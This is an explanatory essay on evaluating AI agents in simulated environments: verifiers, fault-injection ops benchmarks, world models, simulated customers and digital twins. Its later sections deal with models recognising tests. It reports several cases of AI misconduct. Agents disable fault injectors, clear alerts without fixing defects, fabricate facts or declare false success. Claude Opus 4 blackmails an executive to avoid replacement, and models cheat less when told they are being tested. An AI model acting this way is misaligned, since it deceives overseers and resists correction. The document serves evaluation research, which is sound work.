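Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026) built a replica support desk at Uber, described in *Beyond Static Evaluation*. The agent can look up a customer's account, orders and earlier messages, and search the company's policies. It can also issue a refund, order a replacement or lock an account, but these actions change only a database inside the replica. When the agent finishes, a verifier compares the final state with a prepared answer. ServiceNow's EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark that covers eight business domains, also marks agents by the final state of its databases. Marking by final state leaves agents free to choose their own route, but the verifier has to recognise a correct result.

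*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from a team at the Chinese company Tencent, sets two conditions for every task it uses in reinforcement learning:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1.$$

Here $R$ is the verifier's result, $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the state of the computer at the start, and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is a reference end state in which the task is complete. Suppose the task is to change the delivery address on order 1042. If the verifier only checked that the order existed, it would return 1 at the start, and an agent could pass by doing nothing. If it looked for the address in the wrong field, it would return 0 even at the reference end state, and no agent could pass.

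These conditions test the verifier on only two states, and an agent can leave the computer in many others. A verifier that searches the customer's whole file for the new address meets both conditions, but it also accepts an agent that changed the billing address instead, or the address on every one of the customer's orders. Another verifier might meet both conditions and still reject a correct address because it has "Street" where the reference has "St."

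The reference state and the verifier may also reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. To make this less likely, the Tencent team has one program prepare the start and end states, while a separate AI agent writes the verifier from the task description alone. The team then checks that the verifier rejects a plausible but wrong result, such as the new address on a neighbouring order, and accepts a correct result that differs from the reference state. Agents' attempts at the task reveal further errors, because they sometimes reach states nobody expected.

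A verifier that checks only the final state of the database can't detect mistakes in what the agent told the customer. For example, an agent might correctly refuse a refund but cite a rule that doesn't exist. Arora and colleagues report that when they rewarded only the outcome, agents misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the episodes that earned the reward, and made up facts in about 3.8% of episodes. The paper doesn't show the data behind these figures. The improved verifier compares the agent's factual claims with what its tools returned, and counts records before and after the task to catch any that the agent created needlessly.

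A copy also needs believable contents. According to *UI-Mate*, files written by a language model tend to be shorter and more alike than real ones, and may contain placeholders that give agents a shortcut. The Tencent team therefore uses real documents where it can. It also randomises the wallpaper, layout and application settings.

Unwritten habits are harder to copy. For example, an instruction to prepare the monthly report rarely specifies the template, folder or file name. For each of 33 long office tasks, the Tencent team showed its agent a worked example from a successful run of that task, and the success rate rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. The examples also showed how to operate the applications, so learning the habits probably explains only part of the improvement.

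### Breaking servers on purpose

A large online service consists of many small programs that depend on one another. Kubernetes is a widely used system that manages these programs and restarts those that crash. Microsoft's AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench are benchmarks that install such a service, send it artificial traffic and inject a fault, such as a blocked network connection. The agent has to find the fault and, in some tasks, repair it. The developers know the right answer because they planted the fault, whereas engineers may disagree for weeks about the cause of a real outage.

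*AOI* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old, solved 57.0% of 86 AIOpsLab tasks. The model succeeded in 10 of 13 repair tasks but only 2 of 13 root-cause tasks. Some repairs, such as restarting a service, work even when the cause is unknown. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab lists an average score of 78.75% for an agent running on the much older GPT-4. The older model's higher score probably reflects differences in the tasks, the averaging method and the software around the models.

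In May, the testing company Artificial Analysis and IBM released *ITBench-AA* (2026), a newer version of ITBench with 59 incidents. The agent receives saved alerts, logs and settings from an incident and has to name the components that caused it. An answer that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of named components that were true causes, so naming the only cause and one wrong component scores 0.5. Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' results page, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

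Some agents lost points by investigating too far. They traced the fault back to the tool that had injected it, such as the controller of a fault-injection program called Chaos Mesh, and listed the tool as a cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. The agents were right in a sense, since the tool had caused the failure. But very few real outages come from a fault-injection tool, so learning to look for one would rarely help an agent diagnose real servers.

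The official answers make this harder to judge. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) notes that in ITBench's Chaos Mesh scenarios, the official root cause is a Chaos Mesh object that the agent can see in the evidence. An agent therefore has to name the object that defines the fault but not the controller that carries it out. The paper's system solved all five scenarios in one such group, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show the system could find a hidden cause from symptoms alone.

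On a live system, an agent may be able to switch off the fault injector. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that the injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run in pods that an agent can find and disable. They add that a program that just keeps restarting pods can "solve" 8 of 18 ITBench repair tasks by clearing the alert without fixing the defect. SREGym hides its injectors and plants defects that the agent has to correct, such as a wrong port number.

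Clark and colleagues tested three agents on their own set of 90 problems, 34 of which came from the two older benchmarks. On those 34, agents with strong models both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 58% to 64% of runs. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, they did so in 15% to 28% of runs, though 13 problems give only a rough estimate. Claude Code's rate on these 13 rose from 28% to 49% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, even though these should have made the problems harder.

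In one of the new problems, each request times out after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief slowdown makes all the requests time out together, and their retries keep the system overloaded after the slowdown ends. In problems of this type, agents usually found the faulty retry settings, but none identified both interacting causes. In another problem, a disk sometimes failed to read data, and every agent blamed the application.

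In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on 20 repair tasks in an online shop, a business-management system and a Slack-like chat service. They confirmed that a reference solution passed each task and that doing nothing failed it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a success rate of 64.3% at its best setting. Average success rose only from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

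The verifier in Incident-Arena checks more than whether the alarm has cleared. It monitors the system under traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed nothing outside its permitted scope. Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared success before the system had recovered, for instance while a backlog of jobs was still waiting. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting again after fixing it. IBM and UC Berkeley found a similar weakness in 310 ITBench attempts, where agents' poor checking of their own work was the strongest predictor of failure.

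None of the 20 tasks has "change nothing" as its right answer, so Incident-Arena can't measure how often an agent would needlessly change a healthy system. It also doesn't compare agents with people, though Fu and colleagues cite a database benchmark in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

Live systems are also hard to reset. When the developers of the graph-guided system tried a live cluster, alerts from one trial sometimes carried over into the next, and the developers reported no live success rate. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) avoids this problem by injecting each of its 754 faults into a live system, confirming the effect and saving what the diagnostic tools would show. Every agent then investigates the same evidence. However, a saved incident doesn't change when an agent attempts a repair, so this method tests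 only diagnosis.

### Faults that nobody thought to inject

These benchmarks include only faults that someone understood well enough to inject. An agent could learn to handle all of them and still be unprepared for a serious outage that starts with a dependency nobody had noticed.

In February 2017, an Amazon engineer tried to remove a few servers from the billing system of S3, a storage service that many websites rely on. A mistyped command removed too many, including servers that two other parts of S3 needed. One tracked where files were stored, and the other allocated space for new ones. Amazon had to restart both, and S3 was unavailable in the affected region for hours. A simulator written from the operating instructions would have shown the billing system losing servers, but it would have shown the rest of the outage only if its developers had known about the dependency and included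 it.

This objection is strongest against an abstract simulator, such as one that represents a service as a network of queues with capacities and error rates. A copy that runs the real code also contains its hidden dependencies, so removing the same servers from a full copy of S3 might well have caused the same failure. But a full copy would be very expensive, and a small one might restart so quickly that nobody would notice the problem. Engineers also change a service's code every week, so a simulator of it goes out of date much faster than a simulator of an aircraft.

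Even so, simulators can test a great deal. Expired certificates, full disks and bad settings are familiar faults, and an agent that can't handle them shouldn't have access to a live service. A well-run service may have only a couple of dozen serious incidents a year, far too few to train an agent on. The basic faults in SREGym allow 3,623 pairings of a fault with a component, even without combining faults. Combinations can surprise even the people who wrote them, since two settings that are harmless separately may bring down a service together. A high score in the simulator is evidence about known faults and some of their combinations, and engineers still need another plan for the rest.

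### A language model that plays the environment

A language model can simulate an application that has no replica. It takes the task so far and the agent's latest action as input, then generates the next page, file listing or error message. Because no program stores the application's state, an order that the agent placed ten steps ago is recorded only in the text of the interaction, and it will be missing from later pages if the model fails to account for it.

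*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured such predictions in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. When a player tries an impossible action, such as taking a cup from a table they have left, the game displays a message that nothing happens. The small model Llama-8B described 86% of impossible actions as successful. Two larger models, Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B, did so for 25% and 27%. When the researchers asked the models to check first whether the action was possible, the shares fell to 32%, 11% and 3%. But Llama-8B then described a quarter of the possible actions as failures.

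An environment that reports success too readily is a poor test of an agent, because the agent rarely meets the errors it would have to handle in reality. Larger commercial models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The models were also bad at predicting what the player would find. Their predicted objects matched the real ones with an F1 score of only 0.16 to 0.18. A better model wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the text doesn't describe what is in a closed drawer. Simulating office software presents the same problem. A model can generate a convincing bank statement, but it can't reliably predict the balance of an account it has no data on. This may not matter if the test is whether the agent can read a statement, but it does if the test is whether the agent can tell if the company can afford a purchase.

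Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a learned environment's usefulness. Chen and Chen cite a study in which the quality of plans made with a world model was only weakly related to the model's total prediction error, but strongly related to its errors on the details that decided the choice. For an agent that pays invoices, a simulated page with the wrong layout can still be useful as long as it correctly shows whether the invoice is already paid.

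### Estimating a new agent's success from old logs

A learned world model doesn't have to write readable pages. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained one on logs of some agents' work and used it to estimate how well a different agent would do.

1. An encoder turns each page or message in the logs into a list of numbers.
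2. A diffusion model learns to predict the next list from the earlier ones and the latest action. It starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, producing the whole list at once. A language model writes one word at a time, so an early mistake can mislead the rest of the page.
3. An adapter converts the predicted list into a form that the new agent can read, and the agent chooses an action.
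4. The model predicts what comes next, the reward, and whether the task is over. The new agent's own probabilities for its actions help steer the prediction.
5. After many simulated runs, the average total reward is the estimate.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks covering question answering, science experiments, household chores and online shopping. Across six settings, the rank correlation between the agents' estimated and actual scores averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.90. Importance sampling, the simpler method of reweighting logged episodes, averaged −0.61. It failed because its weights differed by up to 30 orders of magnitude between episodes.

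However, in five of the six settings, Liu and colleagues ranked only five versions of a single agent, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. Telling these versions apart is much easier than choosing between two good agents. With only five versions, a ranking with one swapped pair of neighbours has a correlation of 0.90, and a random order would do at least that well about 4% of the time (5 of 120 possible orders). For one of the household settings, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The sixth setting is more informative because it mixed versions of two differently trained agents. Its correlation was 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

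The "real" environments were also benchmarks, such as the shop, a program that imitates an online store, so these results don't show how well the estimates would apply to a live website. The adapter and the steering also need access to the agent's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

The study also measured only whether the estimates ranked agents correctly. Developers could use the estimates to discard weak candidates, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough to release. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking agents offline, then running a few real trials on those that rank highest or have the closest scores.

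### What an agent gains by imagining its next step

An agent can also use its own predictions while it works. In WebDreamer, a language model predicts the result of each action it is considering, scores the results and takes the action with the best score. Chen and Chen report that this raised a GPT-4o web agent's success rate from 26% to 37%. The improvement may come from the model's ability to predict what websites will do. Writing a prediction also makes the model put into words information it already has about each action, which might help even if the prediction is wrong.

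Chen and Chen used placebos to separate the two explanations. They collected 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld, each with four possible actions, and used a planning program to find the best one. The agent scored each action from 1 to 9 after reading a short note about it, and only the notes varied. A note contained the agent's own prediction, the true result, neutral text of the same length, the action's purpose, or what the agent had last seen at the place in question. The table shows how often the agent chose the best action in single decisions and the percentage of 134 complete games it won.

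| Note about each action | Llama-8B, decisions | Qwen-27B, decisions | Gemma-31B, decisions | Qwen-27B, games | Gemma-31B, games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Neutral text | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 | – | – |
| Purpose of the action | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Earlier observation | 64.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Agent's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
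| Predictions swapped between actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.1 | – |
| True result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 88.8 | 77.6 |

In single decisions, notes giving the true result improved the agents' choices by 8 to 11 points and swapped predictions made them worse, so the agents were paying attention to the notes. But their own predictions changed performance by at most 1.2 points, about as little as neutral text. It mattered most that a prediction correctly showed whether the action was possible. Llama-8B often got this wrong, and the larger models mostly used this knowledge already when they scored actions without a note.

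In complete games, by contrast, predictions raised Qwen-27B's success by 9 points, which put it two games ahead of the version that saw the true results. Yet when the agent went to a place because it had predicted the target object would be there, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated an earlier observation produced 6 of the 9 points. In a long game, the agent has to search its history to work out what an action would lead to, and the note makes that search unnecessary. With its own predictions, Qwen-27B made fewer trips to places it had already visited. Some of the remaining benefit may come from its guesses about where objects usually are, since 32% is twice the rate for an ordinary first visit.

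The evidence from Gemma-31B is weaker. Predictions raised its success rate by 6 points, but the repeated observations raised it by only 1.5, which could be chance. The model won 77.6% of games when it took its first choice without scoring alternatives. Scoring alternatives without notes lowered that to 70.9%, and adding the predictions recovered most, but not all, of the loss.

These results come from one predictable text game and three fairly small models that looked one step ahead. Larger models or longer predictions might do better. Still, the results are another reason not to use an agent's own forecast as a safety check. Predictions from a better-informed model can help. Llama-8B's choices improved by 5 points when it read Qwen-27B's predictions, while the larger models did worse when they read Llama-8B's. The true result helped most in single decisions, and software can sometimes provide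 it easily. For example, a database can count the records a command would delete before anyone runs it.

### Which workplaces developers can copy

A company can copy its own software most faithfully, because it can install the same version with the same settings. An agent that edits spreadsheets or updates an internal database will meet the same bugs and error messages in the copy as in the original. The data are harder to copy, because real customer records are private and invented ones tend to leave out the duplicate accounts and half-finished forms that cause trouble.

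Copying a service's code doesn't reproduce behaviour that depends on the service's size or hardware. Each system in Incident-Arena ran on one rented machine with eight virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. A machine like this can be used to test whether an agent can find a wrong setting, but not to reproduce a failure that appears only when thousands of servers restart together.

Other companies' services are harder to copy. A developer can imitate a bank's web pages but has to guess the rules behind them, such as which payments trigger a fraud check, and the bank can change those rules without notice. People are even harder to imitate, and language models playing customers or colleagues may behave quite differently from real ones.

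Many jobs involve several software systems at once. An agent that books a business trip might read a calendar, look up the travel policy, buy a ticket and file an expense claim. The company can copy its own calendar and expense system almost exactly, but it can only imitate the airline's website. A test using these replicas can show whether the agent picks the right dates and follows the policy. It can show what the agent does when the fare rises between search and payment only if someone built that change into the imitation website.

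## When people, or the agent itself, behave differently in simulation

An agent that handles refunds has to talk to customers, and one that books repairs has to agree a time and price with a contractor. Recorded conversations are a poor test of such an agent because they can't respond to what it writes. InfoQ's podcast *Simulation Can Tell You What Your Agents are Actually Doing* instead recommends simulations with many different personas, goals and unusual cases. A second language model usually plays the other person, so the quality of the test depends on how well that model imitates people. The test is also informative only if the agent behaves as it would in real use, which is doubtful for some recent models.

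### How a language model plays a customer

τ-bench is a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. As *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains, the simulated customer receives written instructions with a goal, such as exchanging a jacket for a larger size. It exchanges messages with the agent, which can look up orders and change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends in exactly the prepared state and its messages contain the information that the customer needed.

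The customer's instructions also say to reveal information gradually and to end the conversation only when the goal is met. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that such a customer can't decide against the purchase or lose patience and leave. This matters little for a simple exchange, but a sales agent's result depends mostly on whether the customer stays.

Simulated customers don't always follow their instructions either. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that in nearly a quarter of successful τ-bench runs, the simulated user broke its instructions. If a simulated customer is told to give an order number only when asked but volunteers it, the agent gets credit for an easier task than the developers intended. Some developers also train agents against simulated users, and these agents may learn habits that work only on the model playing the customer, just as agents trained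 in a learned simulation of a video game exploited the simulation's errors.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two common ways to make a model imitate somebody more specific. Researchers can give the model background traits, such as age and education, or a particular person's past answers and interviews. They call the second kind of imitation a digital twin, although it usually isn't updated with live measurements.

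### Twins of 1,784 people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared such twins with the people they were meant to copy. Each person had spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. To create each twin, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a prompt containing all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters. They then ran 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation, in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions.

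Before running the studies, the researchers registered 164 outcomes and the main ways they would score them. They made no predictions about how well the twins would do, and they looked for systematic distortions only afterwards, so the findings about distortions are more tentative than the scores.

The first score measures how close a twin's answer is to its human's, as a share of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is $1 - 1/6 \approx 0.83$. The second score is the correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers tend to have twins that do too.

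| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 background traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers get. Twins built with hundreds of extra answers were barely more accurate than those built from 14 background traits alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The extra answers did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who answer 2 and 4. Twins built from background traits might both say 3, while full twins might say 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but the full twins are in the right order.

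Even so, a correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models did no better overall, and the best configuration reached 0.232. An earlier study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across different questions for each person. That test is easier because a model can do well by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with.

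The twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error you would get from asking only ten real people. Asking even a million twins would not remove the error, because they share the same bias.

The researchers describe five distortions, including too little individuality. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of their own humans. Another distortion is stereotyping, since the twins' answers were closer still to those of versions built from background traits alone. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Finally, they showed ideological leanings, trusting other people more than their humans did, accepting hiring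 by algorithm more readily and finding targeted advertising less intrusive.

The fifth distortion is excessive knowledge and rationality. The twins tended to answer every question correctly, and in a new experiment they failed to show the human tendency to stay with the default option. They showed it strongly in a famous older version of that experiment, probably because the published result was in the model's training data. A developer who checks simulated people only against textbook findings could therefore be falsely reassured, like a trader who backtests a model on years covered by its training data.

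Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reports that the study has since appeared in *Science Advances*. The *Science News* article *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) almost certainly covers the same study, so it shouldn't count as a second finding. Separate work from the Pew Research Center, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that simulated survey respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

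Better data about each person may help. A later version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) applied the tests of Peng and colleagues to its own simulations. Those built from rich self-reports agreed with their humans on 70 to 73% of answers. They also agreed more with their humans than with the underlying model, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. The two projects used different data and questions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the kind of self-report. A company that wants to simulate its customers is unlikely to have nearly this much information about them.

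### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how simulated people affect a test of an agent, which surveys don't show. In the study, 451 people played the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and were compared with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was the same for both and ran on GPT-5.2.

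The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some. Differences in how people and models wrote may explain the gap. People wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and when something went wrong they were more likely to suggest another approach than to complain.

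Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\big).$$

The four $D$ terms compare style, the amount of information per message, expressions of uncertainty and reactions to errors. For each feature with value $M$ in the model and $H$ in people, the score is $100 \times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$, so GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness. ECE is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's. One group of people scored 92.7 against the others, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

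A realistic style and realistic results don't always go together. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 on style, but its ECE was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers also told GPT-5-mini to imitate the human habits they had found. Some features became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

Results from models trained specifically to act as users are harder to interpret, because a lower success rate for the agent doesn't prove that the simulated user is more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes research in which such models made AI assistants look much worse, and attributes this to the models' greater realism. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised models, and the agent's success rate was also lower with each of them than with human users. But they think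 these models were bad at following the role, and one of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

In the human trials, people also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. It isn't clear which is right, because customers can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record, while the benchmark has known errors and rejects valid solutions other than the expected one. GPT-5.1's ratings couldn't replace people's, since it overrated how human the agent seemed by more than half the length of the scale.

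The participants were role-playing, so no one had lost a real suitcase or was waiting for their own money. Real customers may well be less patient, which would make the true gap larger.

### From one person to a crowd

Testing an agent that announces a price rise to 10,000 customers requires simulating how those customers influence one another. Even excellent simulations of individual customers may not be enough, as a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. His example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to a bank run. Suppose each of 100 depositors will withdraw their savings once a certain number of others have done so, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first depositor withdraws unprompted, which sets off the second, then the third, until all 100 have withdrawn.

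Now suppose a simulation copies 99 of the depositors perfectly but gives the one with a threshold of 1 a threshold of 2. The first depositor withdraws, nobody follows, and the bank survives, although the average threshold has changed by only 0.01. The result is just as wrong if the simulated depositors are all too close to the average, as the twins of Peng and colleagues were. With 100 thresholds of about 50, nobody withdraws at all.

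Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) review 74 recent studies of simulated societies in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. They warn that the answers of thousands of different personas can drift towards the same socially acceptable middle, creating false agreement. They also warn that a realistic setting can make the simulated people in it seem better tested than they are. For example, a traffic simulator may have an exact road network but contain drivers who choose routes as no real commuter would.

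Small choices by the programmer can affect a simulation's results as much as the people being simulated do. Ferrara (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Minor changes to the format of the personas or the wording of the rules shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The change that caused this shift in one leading model shifted the rate in another by only 1 point, so a check on one model is little evidence of how another will behave.

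Taillandier and colleagues accept simulated people in games and training exercises, where a plausible story is enough. They also accept them for generating hypotheses, provided the pattern holds across new random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of model. They think current methods cannot support precise forecasts, such as the effect of a policy on an election.

### Opponents who learn

People also change their behaviour in response to the agent. If a support agent offers a discount to anyone who threatens to cancel, customers will tell one another, and more of them will threaten. Simulated customers based on last year's conversations won't do this, because threatening to cancel gained customers nothing then. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that past patterns are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy because people adjust to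 it. The same problem arises faster in markets, where prices react to the agent's own orders.

Deliberate opponents are worse. Suppose an agent that pays invoices accepts 1 in 1,000 forgeries in a simulated test. If a fraudster sends 1,000 different forgeries and the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

A fraudster who finds a forgery that the agent accepts can send it again. An agent that accepts 0.1% of forgeries in a test can therefore end up accepting nearly all of those that follow the first success, until someone notices. A fixed set of simulated forgeries can measure only the first rate. Developers can get closer to the second by letting people or a language model attack the agent repeatedly and learn from each refusal. A successful attack reveals a real weakness, but even if every attack fails, a more inventive or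 patient fraudster may still succeed.

### Where a crude imitation is enough

Simulated people are fast and cheap, and developers can repeat the same conversation after every change to the agent. They also help expose obvious faults. If an agent can't process an exchange for a polite customer who supplies every detail, it probably won't manage with an irritated one who writes only "wrong size". Developers still need to read the failed conversations, in case the simulated customer caused the failure.

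Comparing agents is another reasonable use, as long as the simulated customer makes the task easier for all of them by about the same amount. If one agent is good at asking for missing details and another tends to guess, a customer who provides everything in the first message removes the first agent's advantage and may even reverse the ranking. Zhou and colleagues can't say how often this happens, because their study tested only one agent with people.

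They recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. These paired conversations could also correct the simulated success rate, as paired trials do for a robot arm. The people should resemble the agent's real users. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, simulated customers on τ-bench's retail tasks imitated some demographic and dialect groups less accurately than others, so an agent could pass the test and still serve some customers badly.

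### When the agent recognises a test

A distillation column responds to a command in the same way whether or not anybody is running a test. A language model may respond differently if something in its input suggests a test, and this causes an error even in a perfect simulator. Let $V$ be the score in the real system and $\hat{V}$ the score in the simulator, and let $\pi_{\text{work}}$ and $\pi_{\text{test}}$ be the agent's behaviour in each setting. The total error is then

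$$V^{\pi_{\text{work}}} - \hat{V}^{\pi_{\text{test}}} = \big(V^{\pi_{\text{work}}} - \hat{V}^{\pi_{\text{work}}}\big) + \big(\hat{V}^{\pi_{\text{work}}} - \hat{V}^{\pi_{\text{test}}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the simulator's error, which the simulation lemma bounds. It applies only when the policy is the same in simulation and in reality, so it doesn't cover the second bracket. Making the simulator's physics more accurate reduces only the first bracket.

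In 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to detect emissions tests, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn during training to behave differently in tests even if nobody intended it to.

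Models now often show signs of recognizing that they are being tested in Anthropic's audits, in which an automated auditor puts a model in many invented situations. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in about 13% of these transcripts that it might be in a test. For newer models, the company also examines internal activity, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 13% figure counts only what the model wrote, so it isn't comparable with the later ones.

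As cheema complains, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model might behave better in a test because it expects someone to check, or worse because it treats the harm as fictional.

Other experiments mostly suggest that agents behave better in tests. In one that Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was probably being tested. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the difference, because the runs that ended in blackmail may have differed in other ways from the start.

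A more direct method is to vary only whether the prompt says the task is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a programming task that offered an easy way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

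The same post suggests that a test can mislead even without such an announcement. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark whose scoring had an unintended flaw.

Recognition also makes it difficult to measure progress. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the tests that it recognises and in 10% of all other situations. If it recognises 40% of tests, the measured rate is

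$$0.4 \times 1\% + 0.6 \times 10\% = 6.4\%.$$

If the next version recognises 90% of the simulations, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The developers may think they have removed more than two-thirds of the problem, even though the agent is no safer in real use.

### Tests that look like ordinary work

One remedy is to build tests from records of real use. Developers take a conversation, remove identifying details and the old model's last reply, and have the new model write its own. Everything before that reply is real, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. In December 2025, OpenAI described tests of this kind and a fault in GPT-5.1 that they could reveal. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the impression that it had searched for information, because an error in training had rewarded superficial use of the browser. This accounted for most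 of the deceptive behaviour OpenAI found in the model's real use. A test designer would have been unlikely to think of such an odd fault.

Like other replays, these tests check only one reply at a time. They also contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that invented tests are written to cover.

For those situations, developers can score how realistic each test looks and rewrite the worst ones. One possible score is how well a judge can tell tests from real use. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues had language models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, and people achieved 0.92. On a realistic set of tests, a judge would score close to 0.5, the same as guessing. Even then, a newer agent may notice clues that the judge missed. Simulated people are one likely source of clues, since they may always be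 polite and have their order number ready, unlike most real customers.

Developers can also compare an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. Researchers at West Virginia University first exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions this way, by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Two cars emitted 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although both models had passed in the laboratory.

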